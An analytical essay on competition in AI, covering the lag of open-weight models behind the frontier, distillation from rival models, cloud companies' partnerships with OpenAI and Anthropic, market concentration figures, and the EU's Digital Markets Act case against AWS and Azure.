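DeepSeek released its models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. If only the frontier is expensive, open-weight models should trail it by a short and fairly stable interval. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this interval as the time from the first day a public closed model reached a given open-weight model's score to the day that open-weight model came out.

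| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was still the best open-weight model, but it had fallen 93 days behind. The real gap may be larger, because companies can reach a score in private before they release a model.

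Other measures put open models further back. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the usual range at 6 to 18 months. Even so, ICLE has the stronger argument about good models, because several companies have come within a year of the frontier, and a leader can charge a high price only for work that no free model does well enough. Athey was describing this constraint when she spoke of two or three good enough open models. But two of the five models in the table, including the best American one, came from Meta and Amazon, which is less reassuring to someone worried about Big Tech.

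AI Now's case is stronger for the best models. Epoch AI explains that a new method that helps everyone equally leaves a company with a tenth of the leader's compute at the same relative disadvantage. To catch up, the company needs methods that help small developers more than large ones, or that large ones are slow to copy. Neither R1 nor Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook the leading models. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on Raschka's index when the top model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

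Catching up may still matter for the race to the frontier. Epoch AI points out that a company close behind the leaders can more easily overtake them later.

### Learning from a rival's model

Distillation could explain how followers come so close with less compute. A developer asks a strong "teacher" model questions, keeps the best answers and trains a "student" model on them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a typical case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. The team paid for each answer once and could reuse it indefinitely. However, the student can't do everything the teacher can, and it still needs its own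 compute.

US officials have since accused much of the Chinese industry of what AI Now suspected DeepSeek of doing. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout 2026) recounts that in July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale. Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September US authorities made a broader accusation against Chinese developers.

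Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The official was defending a policy, and the other two may have had their own loyalties. If American companies manage to block most distillation, how far Chinese models then lag should indicate which account was closer to the truth.

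For buyers, a cheap model constrains prices however its developer trained it. But if the developer had to learn from a leader's model, its success is little evidence that a newcomer could lead. It also raises the question of who will pay to develop frontier models if others can copy them within months. Bruegel, a Brussels research institute, describes this as a choice between allowing free-riding, which spreads competition, and protecting the profits that reward investment. Stout, who writes for the blog of ICLE's scholars, thinks the danger is exaggerated because customers who need the best model will pay for it, and if a free one satisfies them, the best one wasn't worth its price. This argument holds for today's customers, but it leaves open who would train the next model for followers to copy if too few customers paid for the current one.

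### Serving users

AI Now's point about demand is known as the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. Whether spending rises depends on how strongly people respond to a lower price. If the cost of a query halves, spending rises by 50 percent if people make three times as many queries, but falls by a quarter if they make one and a half times as many.

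So far the response looks strong. Goldstein and Salib note that OpenAI charged $10 per million units of input text for its o3 model and $1.25 for its better successor, GPT-5, in August 2025. They also cite reports that the company's revenue was about $13 billion for 2025 and had reached an annual rate of more than $25 billion by March 2026. But customers came for better models as well as lower prices, so the paradox explains only part of this growth. It also predicts only that people will want more compute, not which companies will sell it.

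AI Now fills that gap by claiming that cloud owners gain whether compute is scarce or plentiful, which makes the claim hard to test. It holds as long as customers have no alternative to those owners. Open-weight models offer one, at least in principle, because a business can run them on its own machines or hire a smaller company to do it. A company can therefore serve users without training its own model, but it is much less clear whether it can serve many of them without renting data centers from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. A paper that Truth on the Market quoted in August 2024 found that capable entrants could generally obtain chips and cloud services. The same doubt applies to that finding, because an entrant that obtains them from Big Tech enters the market as a customer of the companies it hopes to challenge.

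Even if it avoided those three companies, it would still depend on Nvidia. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98 percent of the market for data-center graphics chips in early 2024. LPE Project, a blog on law and political economy, traces the dependence further up the supply chain, to TSMC in Taiwan, which dominates chip manufacturing, and to ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce the chips. The City Journal article acknowledged Nvidia's strength and put its gross margin on AI chips above 90 percent. But it predicted that efficient models would weaken Nvidia's hold, since some could run on processors costing less than $1,000 instead of $40,000.

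Events since then offer only limited support. According to Kratsios, Moonshot relied on Nvidia servers in Thailand that were subject to US export controls. If so, one of the most successful followers was still working hard to get Nvidia's chips 18 months after DeepSeek's release. Stout points out that Chinese companies are shifting toward domestic chips, but he attributes much of this to the export controls. Google's own AI chips do challenge Nvidia, as Goldstein and Salib argue, but they also make Google, which already sells cloud services and AI models, less dependent on outside suppliers.

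Stout and AI Now agree that at least some AI models are becoming commodities, so they differ mainly over whether this is a problem. Stout compares open models to Linux, the free operating system, which moved the software business's profits to other products without destroying the business. His examples are Android, which Google supplies, and cloud computing, whose largest sellers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

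## Whether cloud companies control the AI developers that depend on them

OpenAI and Anthropic compete with Microsoft, Amazon and Google while also renting computers from them and taking their investment. Market shares alone can't show whether this gives the cloud companies control. A large market share is different from dependence, which means that losing the supplier would seriously harm the customer, and from control, which means that the supplier can decide or block what the customer does.

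A restaurant depends on its landlord if moving would mean closing for six months, even if he owns only one building in a large city and has a tiny share of the market. But he has no say over the menu unless the lease gives him a veto or he can credibly threaten eviction, and the threat is weak if no other tenant would pay the same rent.

### What the partners agreed

Microsoft has put about $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019. According to the AI Now Institute, OpenAI received cloud services at a fraction of their cost and promised Microsoft billions in cloud spending and a share of its future revenue in return. At first, OpenAI could not use any other company's cloud.

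By spring 2025 OpenAI was free to use other cloud suppliers, such as Oracle, but Microsoft still had access to OpenAI's intellectual property, and its cloud service, Azure, was the only one through which other businesses could build on OpenAI's models. Microsoft was also entitled to 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue, or about $2.6 billion of the roughly $13 billion that OpenAI reportedly earned in 2025. AI Now adds that Microsoft could effectively block OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. That power gave Microsoft real control, though over a single decision. OpenAI's board could in turn threaten to invoke a clause that cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most advanced technology.

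Microsoft and OpenAI settled in October 2025. Microsoft accepted OpenAI's new structure and received a stake of about 27 percent. OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing needs. Within a week, OpenAI had agreed to buy $38 billion of capacity from Amazon. The bargain suggests that each side needed the other. Microsoft used its veto to get better terms, and OpenAI gained more freedom to choose suppliers while committing to spend much more on Azure. The partners have renegotiated so often that these terms may no longer hold.

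Anthropic spread its dependence across more companies. By early 2025 Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic and Google about $3 billion, and Anthropic used both companies' clouds. In November 2025 it added Microsoft, promising to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity while Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion. No single supplier can now hurt Anthropic as badly as before. But all three sell AI products that compete with Anthropic's, so it still depends on its rivals as a group. They could exploit that dependence only if they all acted alike, and so far they have competed for Anthropic's business.

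AI Now also lists Microsoft's deal with Mistral, a French developer. Microsoft invested $16 million, which is too little to suggest control unless the deal also gave it other rights.

### What officials found in the contracts

FTC staff used compulsory powers to examine cloud companies' partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported in January 2025. They found that the cloud companies had rights to revenue and, in some cases, to consultation, exclusivity or a degree of control. The developers had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to switch, reduce other companies' access to chips and engineers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that their rivals lacked. They did not conclude that any of the deals broke the law.

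ICLE's *Clouded Judgment* (2026) dismisses the FTC staff study as offering no evidence that cloud markets are tipping toward one winner. That description is fair, but tipping concerns market share. The FTC staff studied contracts, and their findings are good evidence that AI developers depend on cloud companies.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) addressed control more directly. British merger law distinguishes "material influence" over a company's policy from the stronger power to determine it. In March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained the stronger power, so there was no new merger to review. It warned that this decision should not be read as a finding that the partnership raised no competition concerns. In November 2024 it had found that Google lacked even material influence over Anthropic. It had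 dropped its review of Amazon's investment in Anthropic in September 2024 because the companies' relevant business in Britain was too small to give it jurisdiction.

These reviews support a more limited claim than AI Now's. Microsoft could influence OpenAI, but the CMA did not find that Microsoft ran the company, and the case that Google controlled Anthropic was even weaker.

### Money that comes back

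AI Now describes the spending as circular because part of the investor's money comes back as sales. In a hypothetical deal, a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which must spend $8 billion of it on the investor's servers. If running those servers costs $5 billion, the cloud company spends a net $7 billion (10 − 8 + 5) for a stake worth $10 billion. It also reports $8 billion in sales that no rival cloud company had a chance to win. But if chips are scarce, the company could have sold the same capacity to someone else for $8 billion, so the stake costs it the full $10 billion.

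A revenue share also changes how the partners compete. If a business drops Microsoft's Copilot assistant and pays OpenAI $100 a month instead, a 20 percent share gives Microsoft $20, on top of whatever OpenAI spends on Azure. Microsoft therefore has less reason to compete for that customer, but also less reason to deny OpenAI computing power. The risk of foreclosure is probably highest for developers in which the cloud companies own no stake.

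Auer sees the same deals as a way into the market. ICLE's *Commission’s Bid to Label AWS and Azure as Gatekeepers Misreads Cloud Competition* (2026), which sets out his objections to EU regulation, says the partnerships appear "largely procompetitive". His best example is Anthropic, which in early December 2026 had a higher-scoring model than either of its two main backers, Amazon and Google, so they have been unwilling or unable to hold it back. Nobody can observe whether Anthropic would have found the money elsewhere on freer terms.

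ICLE also argues that developers commonly use several clouds and that the leading partnerships have generally remained nonexclusive. Its evidence is a paper from 2023, when OpenAI still had to use Microsoft's cloud. The claim fits the deals of late 2025 much better.

Smaller cloud companies could give developers an alternative to the hyperscalers. ICLE points to the "neoclouds", newer firms that rent out computing capacity for AI and hold about 5 percent of the market. One of them, CoreWeave, had quarterly revenue of more than $1.5 billion by the end of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. But AI Now noted in spring 2025 that CoreWeave was deep in debt and depended almost entirely on business from companies like Microsoft. If that is still true, a developer that moved to CoreWeave would rely on a supplier that itself relies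 on the hyperscalers.

### How concentrated the cloud market is

Auer's side cites market shares of 28 percent for Amazon, 21 percent for Microsoft and 14 percent for Google as evidence of rivalry in Europe, but CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) and ICLE's own longer brief confirm that these are worldwide shares.

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the three companies contribute 1,421 (28² + 21² + 14²). The total depends on how the other 37 percent is divided. Many tiny companies would add almost nothing, while two companies as big as Google and one with 9 percent would add 473, for a total of 1,894. Only a split close to the second would pass the US threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market.

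The real market is not close to it. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) also lists the smaller companies, none of which has more than 4 percent. With those included, the index for the third quarter of 2026 is about 1,360.

| Quarter | Amazon | Microsoft | Google | Sum of the three squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 29% | 20% | 13% | 1,410 |
| Q1 2026 | 28% | 21% | 14% | 1,421 |
| Q2 2026 | 28% | 20% | 15% | 1,409 |
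| Q3 2026 | 26% | 19% | 16% | 1,293 |

Amazon's decline supports ICLE's point that market shares change, but for years most of the change was among the big three. Their combined share rose from 61 to 63 percent between late 2023 and late 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). It was back at 61 percent by the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic and SpaceX, which had bought the AI developer xAI, entered the top ten cloud companies for the first time. Anthropic, with 2 percent, is an unusual entrant because it has rented much of its capacity from the companies above it on the list.

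Worldwide totals include Alibaba and several Chinese telephone companies, which few European businesses are likely to consider. Open Markets Institute's *Testimony before the European Parliament’s Internal Market Committee* puts the big three at around 70 percent of Europe's cloud infrastructure, and ICLE accepts that Amazon and Microsoft together exceed 50 percent in the EU. If both figures are right, the index is at least 1,650 (25² + 25² + 20²) before counting other companies. A split of 35, 20 and 15 percent would put it at 1,850. Europe's cloud market may therefore be highly concentrated by the American standard even though the world market isn't.

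Even a perfect index would be a poor measure of AI developers' choice of suppliers, because these totals combine different kinds of customers. A company that needs tens of thousands of chips at one site has far fewer suppliers to choose from than a retailer that needs storage.

### The European cloud case

On June 25, 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary view that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure should be designated as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). The law normally presumes that a service is an important gateway if it has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Neither cloud service meets that test, so the Commission has to prove from other evidence that each company has a significant impact on the EU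 market, that its cloud service is an important gateway between businesses and their customers, and that its position is entrenched and durable. The Commission has only once before designated a service without that presumption. That service was Apple's iPad operating system, which had 11 times the required number of business users.

The Commission cited the companies' investment, their long-standing customers and the cost of switching. It also found that AI tools and partnerships have become decisive when businesses choose a cloud, and that AWS and Azure appear to keep much of the new demand within their own ecosystems. This reverses the usual argument about AI, because it implies that the cloud companies need the developers' models to sell cloud services, which fits AI Now's description of mutual dependence.

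Auer objects that cloud is infrastructure that businesses sell to other businesses. "It has no gate and, in any ordinary sense, no end users," he said in ICLE's statement. A shop reaches buyers through Amazon's marketplace, but an app that runs on Amazon's servers doesn't reach its users through them in the same way. ICLE's brief compares cloud to electricity and payroll software, which businesses also need. But the brief concedes that the DMA lists cloud computing among the services it covers, so Auer goes further than his own organization when he argues that cloud doesn't belong in the DMA at all.

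The objection is also weaker for AI than for storage. ICLE praises Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service for giving startups access to advanced models. The cloud companies running those services stand between developers and their customers, much as a marketplace does. The Commission didn't make this argument in its announcement, but it may be the best one for treating cloud as a gateway to AI.

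Auer's second objection is that every share is below 40 percent, the level that EU courts treat as a sign of likely dominance. That may well be true in Europe too, despite the mistaken use of worldwide figures. But the DMA doesn't require dominance. As ICLE's brief acknowledges, the EU's General Court has ruled that the Commission need not define a market or prove market power. The Commission must show that the company's position is hard for rivals to contest and stable over time.

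Auer's side has some evidence on that question. He says about 70 percent of customers use more than one provider. In a 2026 survey of 753 cloud decision-makers that ICLE cites, 83 percent ran work on AWS and 79 percent on Azure, so at least 62 percent must have used both. However, many customers put different tasks on different clouds and would still find it expensive to move any of them. ICLE replies that providers must keep prices low to win new work, which also protects existing customers. That holds if everyone pays the same price, but cloud companies negotiate large discounts with individual customers, so they may be able to charge a captive customer more than one that is still shopping around.

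The evidence on prices is old. ICLE relies mainly on a study that found AWS's quality-adjusted prices fell steeply between 2009 and 2016, and it admits that list prices for some services have changed little since then.

Finally, Auer argues that the EU already has the rules it needs. The Data Act requires all cloud providers to make switching easier and bans switching charges from January 12, 2027, and EU competition law already prohibits abuse of a dominant position. Waiting a year to see how the Data Act works would be reasonable if the harm during that year were small or reversible. Auer also warns that the DMA would burden smaller European providers most, but this is hard to reconcile with the DMA's duties, which bind only gatekeepers.

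On the other side, Open Markets Institute's *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services* (2026) welcomed the decision. Max von Thun, the institute's European director, said that Amazon and Microsoft lock in customers, shut out competitors and overcharge European businesses and governments. He also warned that dependence on them exposes Europe to foreign coercion. This sovereignty concern is serious, but ICLE is right that it can't replace proof of the DMA's conditions, which don't depend on a company's nationality.

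Nearly everyone objects to how the Commission treated Google Cloud, which it left out. The Open Markets Institute fears that this will give Google an unfair advantage. Microsoft told Reuters that ignoring Google's growing power would "tilt the market in a harmful way" (Foo). ICLE doesn't want Google designated but thinks the omission shows that the Commission is really measuring size. Size has also become a weaker reason to leave Google out, since Microsoft's worldwide lead over it shrank from seven percentage points to three between the first and third quarters of 2026.

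In early October, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to adopt its final decisions in November. Stan (2026), who cited the report in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, noted that the date could slip. No announcement of a final decision has been found as of early December.

### What regulators could do about it

British regulators examined the same two companies and took milder action. Ofcom, the communications regulator, found in 2023 that AWS and Microsoft together held 70 to 80 percent of the British market. Even if they split 70 percent equally, their shares alone would give an index of 2,450. ICLE recounts that in July 2025 a CMA inquiry group found that each company had significant market power, and recommended that the CMA's board consider putting both under its new regime for powerful digital firms. In March 2026 the board instead accepted voluntary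 commitments on data-transfer fees and on making different clouds work together. It also opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software, because the company's licensing terms make some of its programs more expensive to run on rival clouds.

Auer presents the British approach as the sensible alternative. But the group that conducted the inquiry for the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) wanted to go further than the CMA's board did, and the CMA can't enforce the commitments itself. The case is good evidence that a regulator can find market power and still choose a light remedy, but it is too early to know whether that remedy works.

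DMA duties would be stricter. Amazon and Microsoft would have six months to comply and would face fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide sales, or 20 percent for repeated violations. The Dutch competition authority, ACM, which is assisting the Commission, lists easier switching and data portability among the duties. Stan also mentions a ban on the two companies favoring their own products, which could matter to a developer whose model competes with Amazon's or Microsoft's on their clouds.

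Lawmakers wrote those duties mainly with consumer platforms in mind, and the Commission is still investigating whether they suit cloud computing. ICLE expects the Commission's report around May 2027, after the deadline for the designations, and calls this sequence backward. Manganelli, in *Integrated Intermediation, Indirect Ecosystem Capture, and the Case for Cloud Neutrality*, also thinks the DMA's model of a platform between two groups of users fits cloud poorly. Even the Open Markets Institute, in *Open Markets Submits Review of the Digital Markets Act*, accepts that parts of the law fit cloud uneasily and proposes amending several duties, but it wants the Commission to designate the companies first.

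Its longer-term goals are still separation and utility regulation, which is the subject of Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons*. In *Taming the Hyperscalers*, von Thun and Colville add a duty to serve customers on fair and equal terms. This duty would protect a developer from a supplier that wanted to favor its own models, but it would be hard to apply during a chip shortage because someone would have to decide which customers wait.

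Separation would remove the motive for favoritism only if it also covered the cloud companies' stakes in developers. An independent Azure that owned part of OpenAI would still have a reason to give OpenAI better service than it gave Anthropic. Separation could also cut off a source of funding that helped both developers grow.

Most of these measures do not change the partnership contracts. Free data transfers do little for a developer that has committed to spend $250 billion with one supplier. To reduce that dependence, a regulator would have to limit how long such commitments last or how much of a developer's spending they cover. Competition authorities can already challenge terms like these case by case, as ICLE prefers, but they would have to show that the terms harm competition.
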